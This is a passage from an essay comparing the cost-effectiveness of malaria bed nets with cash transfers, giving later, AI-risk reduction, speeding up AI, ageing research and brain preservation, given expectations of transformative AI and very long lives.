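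As recently as January 2026, the rate under discussion was 4%. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarises three expert evaluations of the review. One significant criticism was that discounting proportional gains in consumption at 4% is equivalent to discounting fixed gains at more than 7%. GiveWell values a gain as a share of a person's income, and if incomes grow by 3% a year, an extra $100 a year becomes a smaller share over time. A funder that discounts dollars at 7% is therefore about as patient as GiveWell.

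Fast growth would increase this effect. If incomes in poor countries grew by 20% a year, as in Amodei's dream scenario, then after ten years an extra $100 would be about a sixth as large a share of income as it is today. Deworming would then lose most of its value, even if nobody died and every treated child earned the extra wages.

### How funders weight health against income

GiveWell's comparison of nets and cash depends on how many doublings of consumption it judges to be worth as much as one life. GiveWell says it is dissatisfied with its current approach, which it pieced together from several projects. In early 2019, its staff used their personal values to put a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. They valued averting deaths, especially young children's, much more highly relative to income than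 the staff did. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. It took the differences in weight by age from a 2020 survey of about 70 large donors.

The average death under five in the Nigerian example now counts for 116 units, well over twice the 2019 figure for a child. GiveWell made that increase without considering AI, and it is almost as large as the threefold increase from AI in the base example.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, similarly used to value a year of healthy life as much as multiplying a person's income by about 2.7 for a year (one natural-log unit of income). It doubled that weight to two units after reviewing how people trade money for safety. In studies of poorer countries, people in rural Bangladesh appeared to value a year of life at about 62% of a year's income, while people in China valued it at about seven times a year's income. That elevenfold range is larger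 than most adjustments a donor might make for AI.

Two log units equal about 2.9 doublings, 25% more than GiveWell's 2.3. Coefficient Giving still gave health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell did, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), which also estimates that 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health.

GiveWell is putting more effort into raising incomes. It says that since May 2026 it has required most grants to be at least six times as cost-effective as its benchmark, the value of giving cash to someone in extreme poverty without counting wider effects. GiveDirectly's programme falls short of this, at three or four times the benchmark even when GiveWell includes those effects. But GiveWell has introduced a different threshold for programmes aimed at incomes, because it regards its moral weights as a necessary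 tool and not as the truth. A donor who expects transformative AI soon could support this shift and still want to know which of the new grants will produce benefits within a few years.

The clearest sign that a large funder is considering whether AI should change these weights is the call for proposals that Mousa wrote about, Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. It offers $10–30 million in total and had a deadline of 21 August. One of its examples of projects costing less than $100,000 is research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, which might lead to "significantly different weights on health relative to income". The call doesn't specify which way the weights should move.

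It also excludes human extinction and catastrophe from the research, because another of Coefficient Giving's funds covers them. Researchers could still study longer lives, cheaper medicine and rapid growth, most of which make averting deaths more valuable relative to raising later wages. But they would miss the futures in which cash transfers do more good than bed nets. On GiveWell's figures, if transformative AI arrives in five years, cash does more good only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 60%.

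## Comparing life-saving with giving later, reducing AI risk and other options

Besides cash and deworming, the alternatives to malaria nets include investing the money to give away later, paying for work that makes catastrophe less likely, and funding research on ageing. The benchmark for all of them is the base example, in which $5,000 spent on nets buys 189 expected years, or about $26 per expected year.

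### Giving now or later

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, one of GiveWell's main funders, decided to raise its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the rise as a one-off surge. The main reason is that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient Giving's money, and other donors will probably have far more to give in the coming years. The cheapest ways to save lives will then run out sooner and each further life will cost more to save, so Coefficient Giving wants to save more lives now. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums. The expected money depends on volatile assets, and Coefficient Giving says it may never come.

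AI is "a secondary factor" in deciding when to give. If the transition to transformative AI goes safely, the world could become much richer and global health donors could have less to do. Anyone with a fixed sum for global health should then spend it sooner. The funder's leaders disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

The argument from falling need would hold even if nobody ever slowed ageing, and it favours a wider range of grants than the argument from long lives does. For example, Coefficient Giving recently paid $6.3 million to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial, and $10.2 million to add iron to wheat flour in India. Falling need is a reason to make both grants sooner. The prospect of very long lives is a strong reason to fund the antibiotic sooner, but it adds little to the case for the flour, which mainly treats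 anaemia.

Both arguments favour giving now, and so does the possibility of catastrophe, because money still unspent when everyone dies will have helped nobody. In an online discussion, a biologist argued for giving aggressively in the near term because, whether AI went horribly or wonderfully, nobody would need the biologist's help much in 2040.

Coefficient Giving has also lowered its standard for grants, so a health programme now has to save a year of healthy life for about $100, up from about $50. At $100 a year, a funder would pay up to $6,000 to avert a death if that added sixty years of life. If it counted 189 years, it would pay up to $18,900, and many programmes that now look too expensive would qualify. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Coefficient Giving counts the extra years.

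Giving faster also has limits, because nets can take years to reach people. The record grant for nets in the DRC pays for about 90 million, but Coefficient Giving expects the campaigns to run from 2027 to 2029. A donor who thinks transformative AI is five years away would need to count the years of protection before then from when children start sleeping under the nets.

The simplest case for giving later is that invested money grows. Suppose it earns 5% a year after inflation, and each year there is a 3.8% chance that AI makes the money useless for global health. (At that yearly rate, the chance of transformative AI reaches 50% in about 2044.) After a year, $5,000 is worth about $5,050 in expectation, so waiting saves more lives only if the cost of saving a life rises by less than 1%. With a 10% yearly chance, the expected value falls to $4,725. These calculations slightly understate the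 value of waiting, because AI that transforms rich economies would not end malaria in the DRC in the same year.

Another participant in the biologist's discussion thought more people might need help in the future. If AI replaced most human labour, billions of people could be out of work without savings, while investments earned high returns. A donor who had saved would then have more money and more people to help. This is a good reason to save some money for a future in which AI makes poor countries poorer, but a weaker reason to delay buying nets, since children who die in the meantime get nothing from the fund.

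The strongest case for giving later may be that donors could pay for the ageing treatment itself. The earlier breakdown of the good outcome leaves a 30% chance (80% × 50% × 75%) that the treatment exists but the child can't get it. After five years at 5%, $5,000 grows to about $6,380. If that bought one seven-year-old a complete halt to ageing, it would add about 1,345 years. A 30% chance of that is an expected gain of about 400 years, more than twice the gain from nets.

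On these figures, saving money to pay for the treatment later beats buying bednets now if the treatment costs less than about $13,600 per person. This assumes that one payment is enough, that nobody else would have paid, and that lack of money is the obstacle. The fund couldn't quickly supply missing clinics and regulators. A donor who believes in radical life extension but doubts that poor people will get it should still take this option seriously.

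### Reducing the risk of catastrophe

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point saves 83 million lives in expectation. Averting that many deaths with bed nets at $5,000 each would cost $415 billion, even if nets could be scaled up that far at the same price. Counting only people alive today, work on AI risk beats nets if it can cut the risk by a percentage point for less than $415 billion. To match nets, a $1 billion programme would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,500.

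The possibility of very long lives does little to change this comparison because it raises the value of both options by similar amounts. The average person alive today has about forty ordinary years left, so a catastrophe in five years would take away 35 of them. In the base example, one in nine of the futures without a catastrophe brings the good outcome, where escaping catastrophe is worth 1,400 years. Escaping catastrophe is therefore worth 1/9 × 1,400 + 8/9 × 35, or about 187 years, to the average person. Saving a toddler from malaria is worth 189 years.

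| | No life extension | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years from averting a child's death | 54.5 | 189 |
| Expected years per living person from cutting catastrophe by one point | 0.35 | 1.87 |
| Deaths averted that would be worth as much as the one-point cut | 53 million | 82 million |
| Cost of averting them with nets | $267 billion | $410 billion |

Counting long lives favours risk reduction by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what reducing the risk costs. Long lives matter more for how the two options interact. All but five of the saved child's 189 years come after transformative AI arrives and would be lost in a catastrophe. Each percentage point cut from the risk therefore adds about two years to the life expectancy of every saved child, and each saved child is one more person whom safety work protects. But if a donor puts the chance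 of catastrophe at 10%, then by that estimate the child already has a 90% chance of keeping those later years. The child's dependence on AI safety is therefore not enough to decide which option does more good per dollar.

That depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk from AI by a percentage point. One estimate that effective altruists discussed online was that AI safety work could save the life of someone alive today for $375, compared with $4,500 at the time for GiveWell's charities. It started from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1%. The analyst assumed thirty years of spending, an initial risk of 10%, and that the 1% meant a hundredth of that risk. On those assumptions, $3 billion reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million of 8 billion people in expectation. At that rate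 a full point costs $30 billion, about a fourteenth of the $415 billion it would cost with nets.

The same analysis gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for reducing existential risks in general. The range came from a proposal to fund projects that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion. As one reader pointed out, those amounts are what someone thought funders should be willing to pay, and they don't show that any project can achieve the reduction at that price.

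The $375 estimate is also uncertain. It comes from a guess that was already several years old, and the analyst had to choose how long the spending would last. Another reader thought that extra donations to reduce existential risk probably achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars did. If they achieve 10 times less, the cost rises to $3,750 per life, slightly less than with nets. If they achieve 100 times less, it rises to $37,500, more than seven times as much as with nets. Several people also thought AI risk was harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had guessed. One doubted whether past work on it, apart from attracting people to the field, had done more good than harm.

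Preventing a catastrophe also does less good if it is far off. Many people alive today will have died of something else by 2080, so preventing a disaster that year would save fewer of them, and those it saved would have fewer ordinary years left. The benefit is also smaller if the disaster wouldn't kill everyone. If an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point would save about 42 million people in expectation, compared with 83 million if it would kill everyone.

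GiveWell can compare death rates among children with and without nets, and its range of estimates for the DRC grant spans a factor of nearly four. But nobody can observe the chance of catastrophe falling from 10% to 9.9%. A $10 million safety project needs only about a one in four million chance of preventing catastrophe to match nets. A chance that small is easy to believe, but it is very hard to distinguish from one in forty million, or from zero.

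A donor who cares only about people alive today therefore has no clear best option. The better AI safety projects could easily do more good than nets, but the average extra dollar spent on AI safety could easily do less. Evidence about which catastrophe a particular project would prevent, how it would do so, and why nobody else would pay for it would help. Someone who also cares about future generations needs much less evidence to choose AI safety, since extinction would prevent all of those future lives.

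### Whether the same argument favours faster AI

If a child who dies of malaria in 2028 loses a chance at centuries of life, so does everyone else who dies before transformative AI arrives. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. On the simplest count, bringing AI forward by one day would do as much good as averting 170,000 deaths, which would cost $850 million using bed nets. A donor who accepts the argument for saving lives now therefore seems to have a reason to want AI sooner.

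The same arithmetic limits how much risk is worth taking to speed up transformative AI. If bringing it forward by a day raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 49,000, it would kill more people in expectation than it saved. For a year, the limit is about 0.75 percentage points, because 62 million people die in a year. These limits assume that everyone who would have died gets the treatment, and they are lower if only some do.

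Bostrom's simplest model, in which the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, favours launching at any risk up to 97%. His later models let people wait while safety work reduces the risk. The formula for the best wait is:

Best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

In this formula, p is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m and n are the yearly death rates before launch and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m at 2.5%, which gives people an average of forty more years, and n at 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105, the fraction in square brackets is 1.07, and the best wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. Waiting is worthwhile only as long as the risk removed by each extra month outweighs the deaths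 during that month.

The table shows the best wait for several cases from Bostrom.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait before launching AI is short when safety work is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and can also be short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years at 3% favors more caution because it shrinks the reward for success. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

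Even in the cautious versions, the best launch date carries a high risk. One version discounts later years, assumes life after AI is twice as good and gives extra years declining value. Its best launch date still carries a risk of 18–22% when the starting risk is 20% or more and safety improves by 10% a year. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

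These waits are too short because Bostrom's value for m, the annual death rate, is too high. He uses 2.5%, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year. His figure gives the right average remaining lifespan only by assuming that a child and an eighty-year-old are equally likely to die next year. Most deaths actually occur in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than the model predicts. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. The true answer is probably closer to ten, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to wait than Bostrom's tables suggest.

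Other objections concern the aim itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the conclusion of Bostrom's paper reckless, though he counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views about AI. He cares about future generations, whom the paper leaves out, and doubts that its calculation reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched an AI system that carried such a risk, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

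Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the discussion of his paper. He said that the person-affecting view may be part of a more complicated view and is worth following through, but he does not claim that it is correct. He added that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and relatively little even to living foreigners. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't answer the point about consent, because most people who would bear the risk can't vote in the countries that develop AI.

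Another critic compared a deal with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years to one in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live that long. Bostrom's simplest model scores the deals equally, though almost everyone would call the second monstrous. The critic thought the first was even worse, because it would probably leave no future generations. Bostrom answered that the model is only about when launching raises life expectancy, and that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance.

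None of this counts against nets, which don't put anyone else at risk. A donor also has little power to speed up AI development. Bostrom thinks when AGI becomes possible depends mainly on how hard it is to build and on investment, which fierce competition already drives. He expects people to have more control over whether to pause once AGI exists.

Averting deaths now also strengthens the case for waiting longer to deploy AGI, because fewer people would die during the wait. If ageing medicine cut death rates to 1 in 1,400 a year before anyone deployed AGI, the best pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. Malaria causes about 1% of the world's deaths, so ending it would lengthen the eight-month wait in the table by about a month. If $1 billion of nets averted 200,000 deaths in a year, that wait would lengthen by about nine days.

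No one will use this formula to set a launch date, but the direction of its result matters to someone who wants AI developers to slow down. If they do, more people will die before transformative AI arrives, and saving lives in the meantime directly reduces that number.

### Research on ageing

Funding research on ageing would be a way to bring the medicine closer, rather than to keep people alive until it comes. One advocate estimates that about two-thirds of deaths have age-related causes, or more than one death a second. If $5,500 brought the end of ageing forward by a second, it would save about one life, for roughly what it costs to save a child with nets. The advocate thinks it would be unreasonable to deny that $173 billion could bring the end of ageing forward by a year, and concludes that $5,500 must be able to bring it forward by a second.

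Reasoning from the large sum to the small one is fair if progress is smooth. The claim about the large sum is a guess, since nobody knows what a year of progress towards stopping ageing costs. The advocate then compares 6,000 years of life for an adult spared from ageing with 100 for a child saved from malaria, and concludes that research is sixty times better. But this comparison leaves out the chance that the saved child also gets the treatment, which accounts for most of the 189 years.

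The comparison is fairer if both groups have the same 10% chance of 1,400 years, or 140 expected years each. About two-thirds of Bostrom's 170,000 daily deaths, or some 110,000, have age-related causes. Bringing the treatment forward by a day therefore adds 110,000 × 140, or 15.4 million, expected years. Spending $1 billion on nets averts 200,000 deaths and adds 37.8 million. To match that, a $1 billion research programme would have to bring the treatment forward by about two and a half days. At the advocate's price of $5,500 a second, it would achieve 2.1 days, so research and nets would be almost equally cost-effective.

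AI makes early research less valuable, because it might soon do the same work much faster. If it fits a century of biology into a decade, as Amodei hopes, a year of progress made beforehand brings later results forward by only about five weeks. To bring them forward by two and a half days, the $1 billion would have to add about 25 days of progress at today's pace. If progress rises in proportion to spending, the $1 billion would do that in any field that spends less than about $15 billion a year. America's National Institutes of Health spends nearly $48 billion a year on all of medicine, and research on the biology of ageing receives far less than that. On paper, ageing research could therefore beat nets by a wide margin.

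The conclusion depends mostly on the proportional assumption, though. Extra money may pay for weaker ideas, or for experiments that cannot finish until old animals die. A donor comparing a research project with bed nets would want to see a treatment that lowered death rates in a trial of older people, or a result that removed a delay AI could not remove by itself.

The biological measure of ageing that Amodei wants could remove such a delay, because even drugs that AI designs have to go through trials. If the measure brought the drugs forward by a year, it would be worth about as much as $150 billion spent on nets, on the same assumptions. Even a 1% chance of that would justify spending up to $1.5 billion. Funding the measure looks like a better bet than trying to discover the drugs before AI does.

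Ageing research might also make AI safer. If medicine were already lengthening lives, people would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence to escape death, and AI developers would have more years to lose if superintelligence went wrong. One longevity researcher who made this argument admitted that nobody had asked developers whether they wanted longer lives. The researcher also thought the strategy would probably not help if AGI came within ten years, and many current forecasts put it sooner than that.

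### Preserving brains

Preserving brains would challenge the premise that people who die before transformative AI arrives miss everything that comes after it. Cryonics organisations cool a body or brain to very low temperatures soon after death, hoping that future medicine can repair and revive the person. Another method fixes the brain's structure with chemicals such as formaldehyde, so that someone might later repair it or copy the mind onto a computer. If either method worked, a person could die in 2028 and still benefit from medicine that arrived in 2080.

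Several readers of Bostrom's paper complained that it ignored brain preservation. One thought it absurd to launch superintelligence immediately at a 50% risk if a later, safer one could probably recover minds from preserved brains. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would make it worthwhile for people alive today to wait longer. He thought there was at least a fair chance that existing methods had been good enough for decades. But almost nobody uses them, and he considered the social obstacles formidable, partly because a person who wakes up long afterwards has lost their place among other people.

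The value of preservation, relative to nets, is the chance that someone eventually revives the person times 1,400 years, with each year valued at the $26 that nets cost. A 10% chance of revival is worth about $3,700, and a 1% chance about $370. Cryonics organisations generally charge tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000, preservation would match nets only if the chance of revival were about 80%. Hardly anyone would put it that high, since revival requires avoiding catastrophe, keeping the brain intact for decades and finding someone willing to pay for the revival.

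Brain preservation would cost less per person if many people used it, and chemical fixation may not need constant cooling. Even so, preservation would be a poor way to help the children whom malaria charities reach. A trained team would have to get to a village within hours of a death, and an institution would have to look after the brain until revival became possible, however long that took. A bed net costs a few dollars and can keep a child alive and with their parents, whether or not transformative AI ever comes.

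Preservation makes more sense for a seventy-year-old in a rich country, who can pay from savings that would not otherwise go to charity and has little chance of living to see transformative AI if it arrives late. For a donor, funding research would be more promising than paying to preserve individual people. The most useful result would be strong evidence that a preserved brain keeps the structure that holds memories and character, because estimates of the chance of revival are mostly guesses.

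Even that evidence would not settle whether the person revived is the person who died. If the only way to revive someone is to build a copy, then on McMahan's view of survival the person who died gains nothing, however well the copy lives. Repairing the original brain would avoid this problem but would require much more from future medicine. Someone kept alive by a bed net until transformative AI arrives would need neither a copy nor a repaired brain.
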